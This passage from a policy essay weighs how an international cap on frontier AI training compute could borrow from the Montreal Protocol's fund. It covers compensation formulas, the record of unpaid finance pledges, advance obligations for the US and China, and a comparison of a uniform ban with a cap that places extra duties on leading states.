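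The two leading states are each other's main rival and both would be cutting, so they would have less reason to object that they were weakening themselves while their rivals caught up. If the cuts were proportional to the number of chips, the United States would have the most to give up, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as stricter inspections in China.

A limited delay for some states might also be safe. The leaders could, for instance, stop at 10^24 FLOP immediately, while everyone else could train up to 10^25 for two years. In the worked example with states L, F and N, L's old model took fifty times more compute than that, so F and N would be building models weaker than one the world already knew how to manage.

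The deadline would have to be short, though, because better methods would let a run of 10^25 FLOP match L's old model in roughly two to three and a half years. After that, the latecomers would be building more capable models than the leaders had before they stopped, and the allowance would become the dangerous kind of exemption.

### What money can replace

The ozone fund had an easy task in one respect, because recipients could give up a chemical and keep what they used it for, such as refrigeration. A state that gives up frontier training loses both the use of powerful models and control over them. Shared chips and open-weight models can replace much of the lost use. Stauffacher thinks that adapting open models gives most of the benefit for development at a fraction of the cost of training new ones.

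Control is much harder to replace. No foreign government can take away a model that a state has downloaded and runs on its own chips, but the state still depends on others to publish the next one. A larger payment would hardly have changed India's mind when it refused the test ban in 1996, because a lack of money wasn't the reason for its refusal.

The fund's way of calculating costs would also be a poor guide. For factories, it covers only capacity that existed before a cut-off date (1 January 2020 for some countries and 2024 for others), so that nobody builds a plant to be paid for closing it. This rule is sensible, but it sends money to countries that already have factories. About 61 percent of the funds approved by 2025 went to Asia and the Pacific and only about 10 percent to Africa. A country that uses less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year for repairs gets $135,000, plus a possible 20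 percent supplement, to make its first cut. Under the same method, a country with no AI industry would get almost nothing, because its loss would be an industry it might have built later. Negotiators would need another formula, perhaps one based on population, and the leading AI countries would argue that they were paying for imaginary losses.

The cost could also be far larger than under the Montreal Protocol. Scher notes that the market for CFCs was worth roughly $10 billion around the time of the Protocol, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The true gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is the size of a market and the second is the value of a company, but it is still very large.

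### Promises of help

Even the ozone fund, the best case, doesn't always get the money it needs. By July 2026 the parties' expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, as VietnamPlus reported. That is 28 percent less than the previous budget and 41 to 58 percent of the estimated need.

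The record on climate is worse. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They were late, and the UNFCCC (2025), the secretariat of the climate convention, reports that governments still disagree about whether developed countries had met the goal by 2022, partly because they have no agreed definition of climate finance. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for a hotter climate, has a target of $300 million a year. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the fund received pledges of less than $135 million at the 2025 climate conference. The 2026 conference in Antalya agreed on a work programme on finance but no new amount, according to Libnanews' *COP31*.

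The Montreal Protocol has a partial remedy. If a developing country can't meet its targets because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived, it can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Until they meet, they can't invoke the non-compliance procedure against that country. This gives recipients some leverage, but an AI treaty could not safely copy it. Anyone who believes that one training run could be catastrophic would reject a rule that lets a state start training because promised aid is late.

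An AI treaty could instead require the leaders to meet their obligations in advance. They could place several years of contributions in a trust, or deliver the shared chips before the cap took effect for other states. If they later stopped contributing, they could be penalised, for instance with a lower limit on how many new chips they may install. The leaders would have to let other states impose this penalty, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in such terms.

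### The two approaches compared

The table compares a ban that is the same for everybody with a common cap that also gives extra duties to the leaders.

| Test | Same ban, old models kept | Same ban, old models deleted | Common cap with extra duties for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in form | Yes | Yes | The cap is equal, but the other duties differ |
| Equal in effect | Weak, because the leaders keep their advantage | Stronger, but nobody can rule out hidden copies, and chips stay where they are | Potentially the strongest, if the leaders deliver the chips and money |
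| Equal say | Depends on who runs the treaty | Depends on who runs the treaty | Depends on who controls the chips and money as well |

A duty can be worded the same for all states and still bind only the leaders, so the loss of formal equality matters less than it seems. A treaty could require every party with more than a million H100-equivalents to idle a tenth of them each year. On present estimates, that would probably bind only the United States and China, but any state that later passed a million would have the same duty. The chemical convention likewise requires states that own chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. Supporters of universal bans can therefore accept most of what the ozone treaty's admirers want.

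The mixed approach has the advantage of covering chips, which inspectors can count, as well as weights, which they can't. Its weakness is that it needs the leading states to keep acting for years, whereas a training ban mostly needs them to refrain from training. Governments are better at signing such commitments than at funding them, so a follower state that accepted a low cap in return for help could be bound by the cap without receiving the help.

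Extra duties for the leaders don't by themselves give other states more say, and in MIRI's draft the two governments that pay are also the two that decide. The ozone fund, by contrast, gives recipients half the votes on how to spend the donors' money. A similar committee could divide up shared chips, and the leaders might accept that more readily than a vote on the cap itself. However, the committee would have no power over how many chips were shared, and the ozone fund's total has just shrunk.
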